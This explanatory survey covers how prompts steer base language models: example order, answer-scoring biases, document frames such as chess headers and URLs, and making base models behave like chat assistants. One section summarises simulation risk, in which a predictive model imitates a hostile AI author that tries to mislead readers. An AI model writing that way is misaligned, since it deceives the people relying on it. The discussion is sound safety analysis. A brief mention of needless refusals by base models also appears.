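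The formula for the weights explains part of this. With a factor of 2.5 per example, the right concept has a probability of just under 50% after five examples. If a different separator or an unlucky join halves or doubles the odds, the probability becomes 33% or 66%, and the model's answer may well change. After ten examples the probability is 99%, and halving the odds lowers it only to 98%.

This fits what Wu and colleagues found when they shuffled the examples for Mistral. They measured the results with the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The score's standard deviation across orders was 0.048 with eight examples and 0.006 with 64. In the task with 13 categories, the standard deviation stayed between 0.013 and 0.018.

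More examples don't remove every effect of order, however. The model also gave more weight to the examples nearest the new case. Putting the illicit examples last led to many more false alarms, while putting the benign ones last led to fewer false alarms but risked missing illicit texts. With 32 or more examples, grouping them by label made Mistral less accurate than mixing them.

A model might behave like this if it treats the examples as one document, but not if it treats them as independent cases. If the last sixteen lines all end in "benign", the document could be a list sorted by label, in which case the next line is probably benign too. Nearby text also often predicts what comes next better than text further back. Reynolds and McDonell's one-example translation prompts failed in a related way, and they advise making clear in the prompt that the examples are separate cases.

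Wording and layout also matter, because a label, an arrow or a line break changes the weights of the sources, just as the stray apostrophe in "tortoise's" did. OpenAI's translation format and the colon prompt were both for translation, but without examples their scores on Curie differed by almost 15 points.

This sensitivity seems to arise when the weights are kept fixed. Logan and colleagues used small sets of labelled examples to train models that fill in blanks rather than continue a text. After this training, a prompt with no instructions or examples often worked about as well as a carefully written one. When they instead kept the weights fixed and had a program search for a good prompt, the prompts it found generally did worse than those people had written.

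### Two biases in reading off the answer

To score a classification or multiple-choice task, researchers often compare the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers and take the most probable one as its answer, instead of having it write one. This method can fail in two ways even if the model has inferred the right task.

One problem is that several wordings of the same answer divide its probability between them. Holtzman, West and colleagues named this in the title of their 2021 paper, *Surface Form Competition*. Suppose that the options for the tortoise question are "100 years" and "20 years", and that a model gives these probabilities (invented again) to what might come next:

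- "100 years": 0.2
- "a century": 0.2
- "about a hundred": 0.2
- "20 years": 0.3

The model gives a total probability of 0.6 to answers that mean a hundred years. But a program that compares only the two listed options marks the model wrong, because 20 has a probability of 0.3 and the listed answer for a hundred years has only 0.2.

On three datasets, Brown and colleagues divided each option's probability by the probability it has after a generic opening such as "Answer:", with no question before it:

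$$\text{score}(c) = \frac{p(c \mid \text{question})}{p(c \mid \text{"Answer:"})}$$

If "100 years" has a probability of 0.001 after the generic opening and "20 years" has 0.003, the scores are 200 and 100, so the right option gets the higher score. Dividing helps only if the other wordings of the answer also take probability away from "100 years" when there is no question, so that the numerator and denominator are too low by about the same factor. It doesn't add the probabilities of the different wordings together. Brown and colleagues used this method where it had improved results on their development data.

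The other problem is that the model may prefer one label whatever the input is. The word may simply be more common, or it may appear more often in the examples or nearer the end. Zhao and colleagues' paper, *Calibrate Before Use*, proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The user keeps the instructions and examples as they are but replaces the new case with something that has no content, such as "N/A". Whatever the model prefers then must come from the rest of the prompt. The user divides each label's probability for the real case by its probability for the empty one and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

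$$q_i = \frac{p_i / c_i}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}$$

Suppose that the prompt with the restaurant reviews gives these results:

| Label | Empty input (c) | Real review (p) | p / c | Corrected (q) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| positive | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.857 | 0.39 |
| negative | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.333 | 0.61 |

Before the correction, the answer is "positive". But the model gave "positive" a probability of 0.7 when there was no review, so the review lowered it. After the correction, the answer is "negative", with a probability of 0.61. With two labels, the correction is the same as moving the threshold, so the program now answers "positive" only when its uncorrected probability is above 0.7 rather than 0.5.

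The correction assumes that "N/A" is neutral. If a missing review suggests an unhappy customer, for example, both the measured preference and the corrected answer will be wrong. The user also has to measure the preference again whenever the examples or their order change, because both contribute to it. The correction can't help if the model has inferred the wrong task from the prompt.

Researchers still have to choose how to read off a model's answer, and the choice can change which models look good. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, compared two methods on 95 open-weight models and almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions. In the first, the model read instructions, the question and the options, then wrote its answer. In the second, a separate language model turned each option into a plain statement, such as "Tortoises live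 for 100 years", and the researchers checked which statement the tested model gave the highest probability, averaged over tokens so that long statements weren't at a disadvantage.

Small models often did much better at ranking statements than at answering. With size, ranking improved slowly and answering improved sharply, so larger models ended up far better at answering than at ranking. Chat models' answering scores passed their ranking scores at a smaller size than base models' did. Bondielli and colleagues think this is because post-training mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into an answer, and has less effect on the preferences themselves.

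Comparing probabilities does not by itself seem to underestimate large models. In an early check on 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues also compared the options' probabilities with the question and all the options in the prompt, and those scores rose with size much as the written answers did. The difference therefore seems to come from including the question and options, rather than from having the model write its answer. For most models, the two most probable statements also differed very little in probability, so incidental wording could decide which ranked first.

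### Base and chat models given the same examples

Wu and colleagues also compared base and chat versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen on their task of finding illicit advertising. Each model saw 32 examples chosen for their similarity to the text it had to judge. The chat version did better in all three families. Base models apparently don't necessarily get the most out of few-shot prompts, even though such prompts were invented for them.

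The reasons are less clear. Wu and colleagues say that chat models follow the task and its output format more closely. A base model that recognised an illicit advertisement but wrote something other than one of the two labels would be marked wrong, and the comparison doesn't separate these cases from real misjudgements. Comparing the probabilities of the two labels would have shown how much of the gap was due to format. Post-training doesn't guarantee a usable answer either. Wu and colleagues dropped one small chat model, Gemma, from most of their experiments because it failed to produce any of the allowed labels up to 59% of the time.

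## How does presenting a task as a document steer the model?

A user can also steer a base model without solved examples by making the task look like part of a familiar kind of document. Reynolds and McDonell's colon prompt for translation did this in a small way, because it looked like a phrasebook entry. Titles, newspaper bylines, web addresses and interview layouts can also serve as document frames. In terms of the mixture of sources, a good frame is text that is common in one kind of document and rare in the others.

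### From a task to the opening of a page

To write a frame, the user asks where the wanted text would naturally occur, writes the opening of that document, and stops where the wanted part begins. Suppose that someone has the abstract of a sleep study (a fictitious one) and wants a summary that a general reader could follow. The obvious prompt is an instruction:

```
Summarize this study in plain language.

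We randomized 212 adults with insomnia to a 20-minute evening walk or to usual activity. [rest of the abstract]
```

Lines like the first one appear in school worksheets, writing guides and saved chatbot conversations, and only some of these continue with a summary. In a worksheet, a word limit or a second exercise may follow the abstract.

Another version leaves out the instruction and puts a cue after the abstract:

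```
We randomized 212 adults with insomnia to a 20-minute evening walk or to usual activity. [rest of the abstract]

TL;DR:
```

People on web forums write "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read") before a short version of a long post. OpenAI used this cue in 2019 to get summaries from GPT-2. It is strong evidence that a summary comes next, but weak evidence about who the summary is for. Forum summaries are short and sometimes flippant, and they can keep all the jargon because the post's author often writes them.

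A magazine page implies much more about the reader:

```
THE STUDY
We randomized 212 adults with insomnia to a 20-minute evening walk or to usual activity. [rest of the abstract]

WHAT IT MEANS FOR YOU
A short walk after dinner may help you sleep
By Ines Marlow, health editor
```

The likely author is now a professional who writes for people without scientific training, so the model will probably use plain language without being told to. The prompt has to include the abstract, but few magazines print abstracts, so the page needs a natural place for it. The user's headline already states what the study found, and if it overstates the finding, the article probably will too.

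Choosing where to end a prompt can be surprisingly difficult. In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) had a model play by continuing the written record of a game. One prompt ended just after his colleague castled on the king's side, which is written "O-O". The model continued with "-O", which changed the move to castling on the queen's side. Carlini fixed this by adding a space after the move, but he generally advises against ending prompts with a space because tokens usually include the space before a word.

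QSTN's *Guide*, a current tutorial for software that gives surveys to language models, shows how much a prompt's last line can matter. It asks Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small base model, what it would most enjoy on a quiet afternoon and lists four options, from reading a book to listening to music. When the prompt ended after the options, the model began to explain that each option "is answered by a percentage", as a report on a survey might. The model wrote "A" when the prompt ended with "Answer: (" or with "Participant response: <<", a layout that imitates a transcript.

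The model gave the four letters probabilities of 0.658, 0.227, 0.054 and 0.061. This demonstration used one question, and reading was always option A, so the result may just reflect a bias towards the first letter. QSTN warns that such endings guide the model but can't guarantee a usable answer.

Most of the older advice on frames comes from experience with GPT-3 that people shared on blogs and social media. Reynolds and McDonell recommend using a person or a situation as shorthand for a long list of requirements. For a moral question, the user could ask Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand instead of spelling out criteria, although each also brings many other opinions. For patient teaching, they suggest a dialogue between a teacher and a student, because that situation already implies the qualities the user wants. They also advise making several parts of the prompt point to the same kind of text.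 This may be good advice, but they measured results only for translation.

### Chess games between grandmasters

Chess offers a way to measure the effect of a frame, because a player's strength has a number, the Elo rating. The best players in the world are rated around 2800. Databases store games as text, with a header for the names, ratings and result, followed by the moves. A user who wants a strong move can therefore write a header for a game between strong players and stop where the move belongs. The main part of Carlini's header looked like this:

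```
[White "Garry Kasparov"]
[Black "Magnus Carlsen"]
[WhiteElo "2900"]
[BlackElo "2800"]

1. e4
```

Carlini used OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, so it wasn't a base model, but it continued plain text as a base model does. It beat Carlini, a casual chess player, and made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand. He thought the famous names and high ratings in the prompt mattered "not that much", but he didn't test this.

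*Debunking the Chessboard*, a longer test of the same model, used a header in which Carlsen, rated 2885, beats Ian Nepomniachtchi. The model played at about 1750, more than 1,100 points below Carlsen's listed rating. The header may have affected how well the model played, but it couldn't supply ability that the model lacked.

The same test also included a header for a made-up tournament with somewhat lower ratings. Changing the header made no particular difference to text-davinci-003, an older model, but that model produced illegal moves in 72 of its 73 games, so there was hardly any good play for a header to affect. Both headers also described players of grandmaster strength, so a comparison of headers for masters and beginners would be more informative.

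The moves themselves seem to matter more than the names. In one of Carlini's games, White brought out the king on the second move, a joke opening called the Bongcloud. The model, playing Black, did the same, which is one of the worst possible replies. Carlini's guess is that people who open like this usually aren't playing seriously, and their opponents join in. (Carlsen has done it himself in a game with Hikaru Nakamura, so the reply didn't even conflict with the header.)

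Carlini then tested the model on chess puzzles, presenting each position after either the real game or a legal but absurd series of moves that led to the same position. The model solved half as many puzzles after the absurd moves. It may have treated them as a sign of weak players and predicted another weak move. Carlini points out that the strange moves may instead have made it lose track of where the pieces were. Testing it on ordinary beginners' games would help separate the two explanations, because beginners' moves are weak but familiar.

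A rating in the prompt can steer play if the training is designed for it. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, trained a system on human games from the website Lichess together with written descriptions of them, many of which gave the players' ratings. The system's moves changed gradually with the rating in the prompt. But the system combines a text model with a network built for chess, and its training rewarded close attention to the description. A base model that has only read game records may have learned much less from the rating lines.

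The chat models GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo tended to give explanations when they got the plain header, so *Debunking the Chessboard* presented the game to them as a series of messages instead. Willison (2024) describes a blogger's theory that turning a game into a conversation greatly lowers the quality of the moves. If so, part of these models' apparent weakness at chess comes from presenting the game as a conversation rather than a document.

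### Web addresses as cues

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, made the frame part of pretraining. They trained a base model with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of web text. For the first 90% of training, every document began with the address of its website, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org", and the model had to predict only the text after the address. The last 10% used documents without addresses, so that the model would also work without them. For comparison, they trained a second model of the same size on ordinary text throughout.

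They then put a suitable web address before the questions in each of ten standard tests. Some addresses were invented, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a test of elementary science. They chose each address without trying alternatives, which would have risked tailoring it to the test. When the prompt also included five solved examples, the address raised the first model's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, and the ordinary model's from 55.7% to 55.8%.

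These are tiny gains. The effects were larger in a separate experiment without solved examples, in which the model trained with addresses saw either a trivia site or 4chan, a forum with a reputation for offensive posts:

| Test | No address | boards.4chan.org | www.factmonster.com |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-Easy | 69.6% | 66.7% | 70.7% |
| ARC-Challenge | 43.2% | 41.1% | 45.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 54.7% | 53.6% | 60.9% |
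| OpenBookQA | 48.4% | 47.8% | 52.4% |

The trivia site did better than the forum on all four tests, by 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA. Some of the smaller differences could be chance, because Gao and colleagues trained each model only once and used samples of 1,000 questions, for which the standard error of a score near 50% is about 1.6 points. Still, competence matching predicts this pattern, because the questions were the same in every column and neither address contained any information about the answers. Solved examples probably reduce the effect because they already provide a lot of information about the source, though the experiments also used different addresses.

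Gao and colleagues also sampled 4,096 short texts from each model and had a classifier score them for toxicity. Starting the texts with Wikipedia's address lowered the average toxicity for both models, but lowered it more for the one trained with addresses. The ordinary model must therefore have learned something about what follows a Wikipedia address, presumably because addresses also occur within web pages.

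Labelling the training documents has a drawback. A model that saw an address before every document throughout training averaged 50.3% on the ten tests when the prompts had no address, 5.4 points below the ordinary model. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation based on experiments with artificial grammars. In the notation of the mixture formula, labels make it easier to learn p(y | x, s), how a text from a given source continues. But the model gets worse at p(s | x), working out the source from the text alone, because the label usually identifies the source. If the prompt has no label and is too short to identify the source clearly, this weakness can make the overall prediction worse.

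An ordinary base model gets few such labels, so it has to learn to infer the source from wording and layout. Document frames depend on that skill and on the model having seen similar layouts. An invented trivia site can work because its name resembles those of real ones. When Gao and colleagues replaced the addresses with random strings throughout training, the average test score was just as high as with real addresses, but a user could hardly have made up a new string that meant "trivia site".

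Two later papers differ on which labels speed up training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that URLs were the only kind of label tested that did, though models trained with labels were easier to steer. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed quality scores and subject labels also sped up training.

### Life stories before survey questions

In surveys, the frame can be an account of the respondent's life. Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, describes Anthology, a method he developed with Moon and other colleagues. They use open-ended prompts such as "Tell me about yourself" to have a base model write first-person life stories, called backstories. They then put one backstory before a survey question and have a base model continue.

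The model's stories won't have the same mix of ages, incomes and political views as the public, so Anthology matches them to real respondents. For each story, it uses the probability that the author has each of the respondent's traits, and multiplies these together:

$$w(h_i, v_j) = \prod_{l=1}^{k} P(d_{jl} = t_{il})$$

Here $h_i$ is a human respondent with k traits $t_{i1}, \dots, t_{ik}$, and $d_{jl}$ is the corresponding trait of story $v_j$'s author. If a story's author is a woman with probability 0.9, over 65 with probability 0.8 and without a degree with probability 0.5, the story's weight for a respondent with all three traits is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

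There are two ways to use the weights. Greedy matching gives every respondent the story with the highest weight, even if somebody else already has it. Maximum-weight matching uses each story at most once and makes the total weight as large as possible. With two respondents and two stories, the weights might be:

| | Story A | Story B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Respondent 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Respondent 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

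Greedy matching gives story A to both respondents. Maximum-weight matching gives B to the first and A to the second, for a total of 1.0, because the other one-to-one assignment totals only 0.7. Greedy matching finds the closest fit for each person, but it may fill the simulated population with copies of the same few authors.

Kang compared the results with the American Trends Panel, a series of Pew Research Center surveys in which people say, for example, whether a given development is good or bad for American society. He reports that base models with backstories gave more consistent answers than earlier ways of giving a model a persona, and came closer to the distribution of people's answers. This also held for demographic groups under-represented in such work. These results are about groups, and predicting a particular person's answers is much harder.

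A long first-person story may work better than a list of traits because it is more likely to have been written by the person it describes. A line such as "a 67-year-old Republican from Ohio" could come from a pollster, a novelist or a political opponent, so the opinions that follow could be a caricature. Kang's later experiments tested whether models answered as a member of a group would or repeated outsiders' stereotypes of it. They used longer stories in the form of interviews, which base models wrote and an instruction-tuned model checked. With these stories, base models reproduced some of the misperceptions that American partisans have of each other, such as exaggerated beliefs about how the other side sees them. Kang attributes this to the stories' depth and consistency.

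### Unwanted habits of the genre

Presenting a task as a document makes everything usual in that document's genre more likely, including things the user doesn't want. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played 439 games against the chess program Stockfish, and 70 of them ended because the model wrote something that wasn't a legal move. In 49 of these games it wrote "1-0", the notation for a win by White.

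That is sensible in a game record once the result is clear. Stockfish analysed 48 of these positions and found a forced mate in 19 and a large advantage in another 25. The header had also recorded a win for White. In several other games, the model opened a curly bracket and began a comment, as people do when they annotate games. The software expected a move, so it counted all of these as errors.

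The magazine page would have similar problems. Articles about health studies often quote a researcher, and the abstract contains no quotation, so the model may well make one up. It may also add advice for readers that the study doesn't support. A better frame might be one of the plain-language summaries that some medical journals print beside the abstract, since these rarely quote anybody. The result would be somewhat less lively than a magazine article.

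An implausible frame can make fiction or parody the most likely source of the text. If the byline on the sleep article is "Albert Einstein, health editor", a humorist probably wrote the page, so the model may continue it with something funny rather than accurate. The "masterful" translator prompt did well on GPT-3, so some exaggeration is harmless. But a user who keeps adding praise and credentials to a byline may get a parody of an expert.

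### Describing a world in which the document exists

The same difficulty arises in the most ambitious proposal for document frames. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) considers how people might safely use a far more powerful predictive model. If a user wanted the solution to an unsolved research problem, for example, the prompt would describe a world in which trustworthy researchers have solved it and published their work, and the model would predict the text of the publication.

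Besides careful researchers, a novelist or an AI could have written the opening of such a page. If the problem is too hard for people, an AI may be the most likely author of a real solution. The model might then predict what a hostile AI would write, including any attempt to mislead the reader. *Conditioning Predictive Models* discusses this danger as simulation risk.

Asking for a more impressive document tends to make the problem worse. The following numbers are invented, and give how many pages in a billion would come from each source and begin as the prompt does:

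| Source | Opening that promises a modest advance | Opening that promises a great breakthrough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human researchers | 10 (50%) | 1 (10%) |
| An AI | 2 (10%) | 1.5 (15%) |
| A fiction writer | 8 (40%) | 7.5 (75%) |

Human researchers rarely make great breakthroughs, so the second opening lowers their share from half to a tenth. An AI and a novelist lose much less. *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues more generally that getting more out of the predicted world means conditioning on something less likely, which adds simulation risk.

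One response is to make an AI author less plausible. The user could date the page to a time before capable AI, or describe a world that had stopped developing it. An early date doesn't help if the solution depends on later discoveries, and people mostly write about a worldwide halt in fiction. To make fiction less likely, the user could include dull details that stories tend to leave out, such as a funding statement and a list of references. But the user is then forging a document, and if the training data includes enough similar forgeries, a good predictor will give some weight to the possibility that this page is one too.

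A more modest reply is that the method only has to be better than the alternatives. Following an earlier analysis by Lucassen and colleagues, *Conditioning Predictive Models* argues that predicting a world where something good has happened can be much safer than hoping it happens. This mainly applies if the model assigns a probability well below 50% to a hostile superintelligence already existing. If the probability is above 50%, the model may predict even an ordinary-looking page as the work of a hostile author.

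A milder version of the problem probably affects today's base models. Chatbots have written a lot of recent web text, so if the user dates the magazine page 2026, the model may predict a chatbot-written article under Ines Marlow's name. A date of 2015 would make a human author more likely.

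## How close can prompting alone bring a base model to a chat assistant?

A user can write the opening of a transcript in which a helpful AI answers someone's questions, and a base model will usually continue it with a reply. The model is predicting the words of the Assistant, the character that answers the user. It presumably pieces this character together from dialogues and descriptions of AI in its training data. With a good prompt, some base models from 2023 came close to their chat versions on single questions. They did worse on follow-up questions, and the gap was much wider for stronger chat models.

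### Writing one side of a transcript

Suppose a prompt opens with a sentence saying that a knowledgeable assistant is talking to a member of the public, followed by a label for the human, the question "How long do tortoises live?" and a label for the assistant. Quiz lists and pet forums rarely look like this, so they lose most of their weight as possible sources of the text. The main sources left are transcripts, in which a reply nearly always follows the assistant's label.

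After writing the assistant's reply, a base model writes the human's next question, because the human speaks next in a transcript, then answers it, and so on. The usual remedy is a stop sequence. When the human's label appears, the program that samples the tokens cuts the text off there and waits for the real user to type. Otherwise, the user would get answers to questions they never asked, and the invented questions would stay in the prompt and affect every later reply. Chat models need less help because post-training teaches them to end a turn with a special token.

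Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, tried a transcript prompt that asked for a synonym of "bright". All four sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2, a 2019 base model, failed, and the smallest produced only alternating labels. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has fewer parameters than the two largest versions of GPT-2, replied that "brightness" is a synonym for "illumination". It then made up almost the same question for the user and repeated its answer.

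Thomas was fairly pleased with the reply, which has the right form but no synonym for "bright". He suspects that Qwen3's much larger training set made the difference, perhaps because it included many transcripts. He had once believed that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, could do this as a base model, but later realised that OpenAI had already trained it to follow instructions.

### Fourteen sample conversations

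Researchers at Anthropic used a much longer prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). It contained 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in all, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote it without much planning, before they had designed any tests. The stop sequence was "Human:".

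"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" tested a prompt made of 14 example conversations on base models with up to 52 billion parameters, using about 200 questions that each had a better and a worse reply. The prompt made the models favour the better reply more often, and it made accuracy rise faster with model size. Both effects also held for harmful requests, although none of the example conversations showed the assistant refusing one. The larger models seem to have inferred, as a human reader probably would, that such a polite character would refuse.

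Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic continuations than smaller ones, but with it the trend seemed to reverse. The prompt also slightly improved the largest models' scores on TruthfulQA. Showing the models solved questions from TruthfulQA helped much more, which suggests they could recognise more true answers than they normally favoured.

People who chatted with the models preferred those given the full prompt to those given a version with only one conversation. Askell and colleagues left out models without a prompt because they would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or produced the stop sequence, so the ratings don't measure the prompt's total effect. On programming problems, the prompt made small models worse but helped the two largest.

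Askell and colleagues also expected prompting to have limits. A model that imitates a helpful person may imply that it can book a flight, because the people in its training data could. An honest model would need to describe its own abilities rather than those of the character it imitates.

### Three restyled examples

Lin and colleagues found that a far shorter prompt could produce much of a chat assistant's behaviour in a base model. Their 671-word prompt, URIAL ("Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context ALignment"), starts with rules, such as being honest and refusing harmful requests, then gives three sample questions with answers. One asks how to torture a friend who stole some money, one asks the model to play a detective, and one asks for common types of renewable energy.

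"Restyled" refers to the answers. A plain answer to the last question might be "Solar energy, wind energy" and so on. The answer in URIAL starts with a greeting, then explains each item in a numbered list, as a chat model might.

Lin and colleagues had OpenAI's models score replies to 1,000 requests on six qualities, each from 1 to 5. Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, averaged 2.90 with a template but no examples, 3.18 with plain examples and 4.33 with URIAL. Meta's chat version scored 4.47. Mistral-7B, another base model, scored 4.63 with URIAL, higher than its official chat version at 4.44. A friendly style directly raises scores on some of the qualities, such as engagement, but Llama-2-7B's score for factual accuracy also rose, from 3.56 with plain examples to 4.16 with URIAL.

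### What the token comparison can show

Lin and colleagues designed URIAL after comparing Llama-2-7B with its chat version token by token. The chat model first wrote complete answers to 1,000 requests with greedy decoding. At every position in each answer, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

On average, 77.7% of the chat model's tokens were also the ones the base model ranked most likely, and 92.2% were among its top three. The remaining tokens were mostly words such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", which set the tone or introduce a refusal. The two models differed most near the start of an answer. Once the text began "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could continue it fluently. Lin and colleagues took this as direct evidence that post-training mainly changes style and that the knowledge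 comes from pretraining.

The figures don't mean that the base model would have written 77.7% of the answer by itself. At every step it saw the chat model's words, including any it would not have chosen. Left alone, it would have to continue from its own choices. If the models agreed with a probability of 0.777 at every position, independently, they would write the same first 20 tokens with a probability of only

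$$0.777^{20} \approx 0.006$$

and the first disagreement would come on average after three or four tokens. Real positions aren't independent, but agreement was lowest at the start, where a different choice affects everything after it. If the base model follows the tortoise question with another question, it never reaches the positions where it would have agreed about lifespans.

High token agreement is also easy to get, since many tokens merely finish a word or a stock phrase. Yet a single token can reverse an answer. When Lin and colleagues asked whether the company Facebook had changed its name, Mistral-7B with URIAL correctly gave the new name, while the official chat version began with "No". In a count of matching tokens, that "No" would count the same as a missing "Hello".

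*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point with chess. A weak program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but knowing which moves to change, and how, could be very hard.

### A second test of URIAL

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, a different team from the one that proposed contextual calibration, tested URIAL on more models. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that each have a follow-up, with GPT-4 scoring the answers from 1 to 10. OpenAI gave them research access to the base version of GPT-4. These are some of the results:

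| Model | First turn, base with URIAL | First turn, chat version | Second turn, base with URIAL | Second turn, chat version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Averaged over both turns, the base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 and the chat version 8.99. Only two base models with URIAL outscored their chat versions, Mistral-7B-v0.1 and Llama-2-70B, and only on the first turn. Lin and colleagues had already tested both. From Llama 2 to Llama 3, the first-turn score rose by 1.59 for the chat version but by only 0.10 for the base model with URIAL.

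The largest gaps are in the second turn. URIAL's examples each consist of one question and one answer, so nothing in the prompt shows how to handle a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues added a follow-up question and answer to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. When they instead left URIAL's examples unchanged and added three two-turn ones, with a line separating the two groups, the score was 6.71, about a point below the chat version's 7.73. The missing follow-ups explain part of the gap, but apparently not all of it.

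### Settings, mismatched answers and more examples

Some of URIAL's success came from how the program chose tokens. Lin and colleagues used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared. With these settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL and 8.06 for the chat version.

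So the examples added only about 0.4 points for this model. Without examples, its scores varied considerably with temperature, because at high temperatures it more often sampled an unlikely token that made the rest of the text worse. The chat version did about equally well at all the settings tried. Post-training had apparently made good answers likely enough that the model still produced them at high temperatures, while prompting had a weaker effect of the same kind.

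Zhao and colleagues also varied the examples, much as Min and colleagues had done with labels. They used URIAL's three examples, then added three more that they had selected for good results. The first-turn scores were:

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.52 | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
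| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 5.53 | 4.48 | 5.10 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 7.02 | 6.83 | 6.98 |
| Answers moved to the wrong question | 5.04 | 5.59 | 5.69 | 2.13 |
| Random answers from the same subject | 6.24 | 4.63 | 6.26 | 5.49 |
| Random answers from other subjects | 4.13 | 1.50 | 3.73 | 4.36 |
| Correct answers | 6.99 | 7.43 | 6.95 | 7.81 |

(The small difference between 6.61 and 6.52 for Mistral without examples is probably noise in GPT-4's scoring.)

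Most of the mismatched examples gave worse results than no examples, whereas random labels had lowered the scores of Min and colleagues' models by only a few points. This is probably because a wrong label such as "positive" is still a possible label for a review, while instructions for frying a turkey are not a possible answer to a question about renewable energy. A page full of such pairs looks like a document in which the replies are unrelated to the questions, and a good predictor will continue it that way. Answers without questions don't show this pattern, and three of them worked almost as well as correct pairs.

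Zhao and colleagues prompted Mistral with up to 50 good examples and Llama-3.1-8B with up to 250, drawn at random from a collection of 4,000. First-turn scores rose at first, then levelled off at somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Choosing the examples carefully worked better than adding more. A search through 100 candidates found a fourth example that raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, compared with 8.27 for the chat version, although the search used MT-Bench itself to choose the example.

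They then trained the same base models on the examples instead of putting them in the prompt. On the first turn, training and prompting did about equally well for Mistral with up to 50 examples. For Llama-3.1-8B, training matched the best prompts only with 2,000 or more examples. On the second turn, training was clearly better for both models, even though the training examples, like the prompts, contained no follow-ups.

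A simple example from Askell and colleagues suggests why. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, the model gives 64 a high probability of coming next. If developers train the model on that list instead, it won't give 64 a high probability at the start of a new text, though it will continue the pattern if someone starts counting. Examples in a prompt are the earlier part of the document the model is continuing, so after thirty single exchanges, the model is likely to predict another one. Training on those examples can make helpful answers more likely without also making the model predict another single exchange.

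### Training on answers alone

Since answers without questions worked well in a prompt, they might also work as training data. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B on the answers from 1,030 instruction-answer pairs, without the instructions. An automatic judge compared its replies with those of a model trained on the full pairs, where a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The model trained on answers alone won 43.3% of the time, and the base model without this training won 2.4%.

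This training never connected answers to instructions, so the base model must already have had some idea of which answers fit which instructions. Hewitt and colleagues checked this directly. In 80.4% of cases, the base model gave a higher probability to the right answer for an instruction than to the answer for a different instruction, compared with 77.4% for the model trained on instruction-answer pairs.

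Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three texts can follow the tortoise question:

| Continuation | Base model | Both answers made 1,000 times as likely, then rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More questions | 0.989 | 0.082 |
| The right answer | 0.010 | 0.834 |
| An answer about pancakes | 0.001 | 0.083 |

The base model already gives the right answer ten times the probability of an answer about pancakes, but it mostly writes more questions instead of answering. Multiplying the probability of every answer by the same factor keeps that ratio and makes the right answer the most likely output.

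This can't be the whole explanation, because training on unsuitable answers also helped. Llama-2-7B won 23.7% of comparisons on general requests after training only on school mathematics problems, and 22.9% after training only on poems. The poetry-trained model explained in ordinary prose how the US states got their names. Training on chess games didn't help, and the chess-trained model answered nearly everything with chess moves.

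Hewitt and colleagues even got a win rate of 24.4% without any training. They multiplied the base model's next-token probabilities by those from three hand-written rules and rescaled the result:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here x is the text so far, w is a possible next token and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The rules made the answer more likely to end as it grew longer, penalised repetition and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. For example, they lowered "I" and "We" because the base model often began needless refusals with them. None of the rules refers to the content of the question.

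These results are impressive, but the win rate was only 24%, against a small model with little post-training. Meta also hasn't ruled out that Llama 2's pretraining data included instructions and answers. Hewitt and colleagues therefore repeated the training experiments on an early OLMo model, whose developers had not deliberately included such data, and got similar results.

### Tests on newer base models

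Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. They asked how much information someone must add to a base model θ before it reaches a score of δ on a task T:

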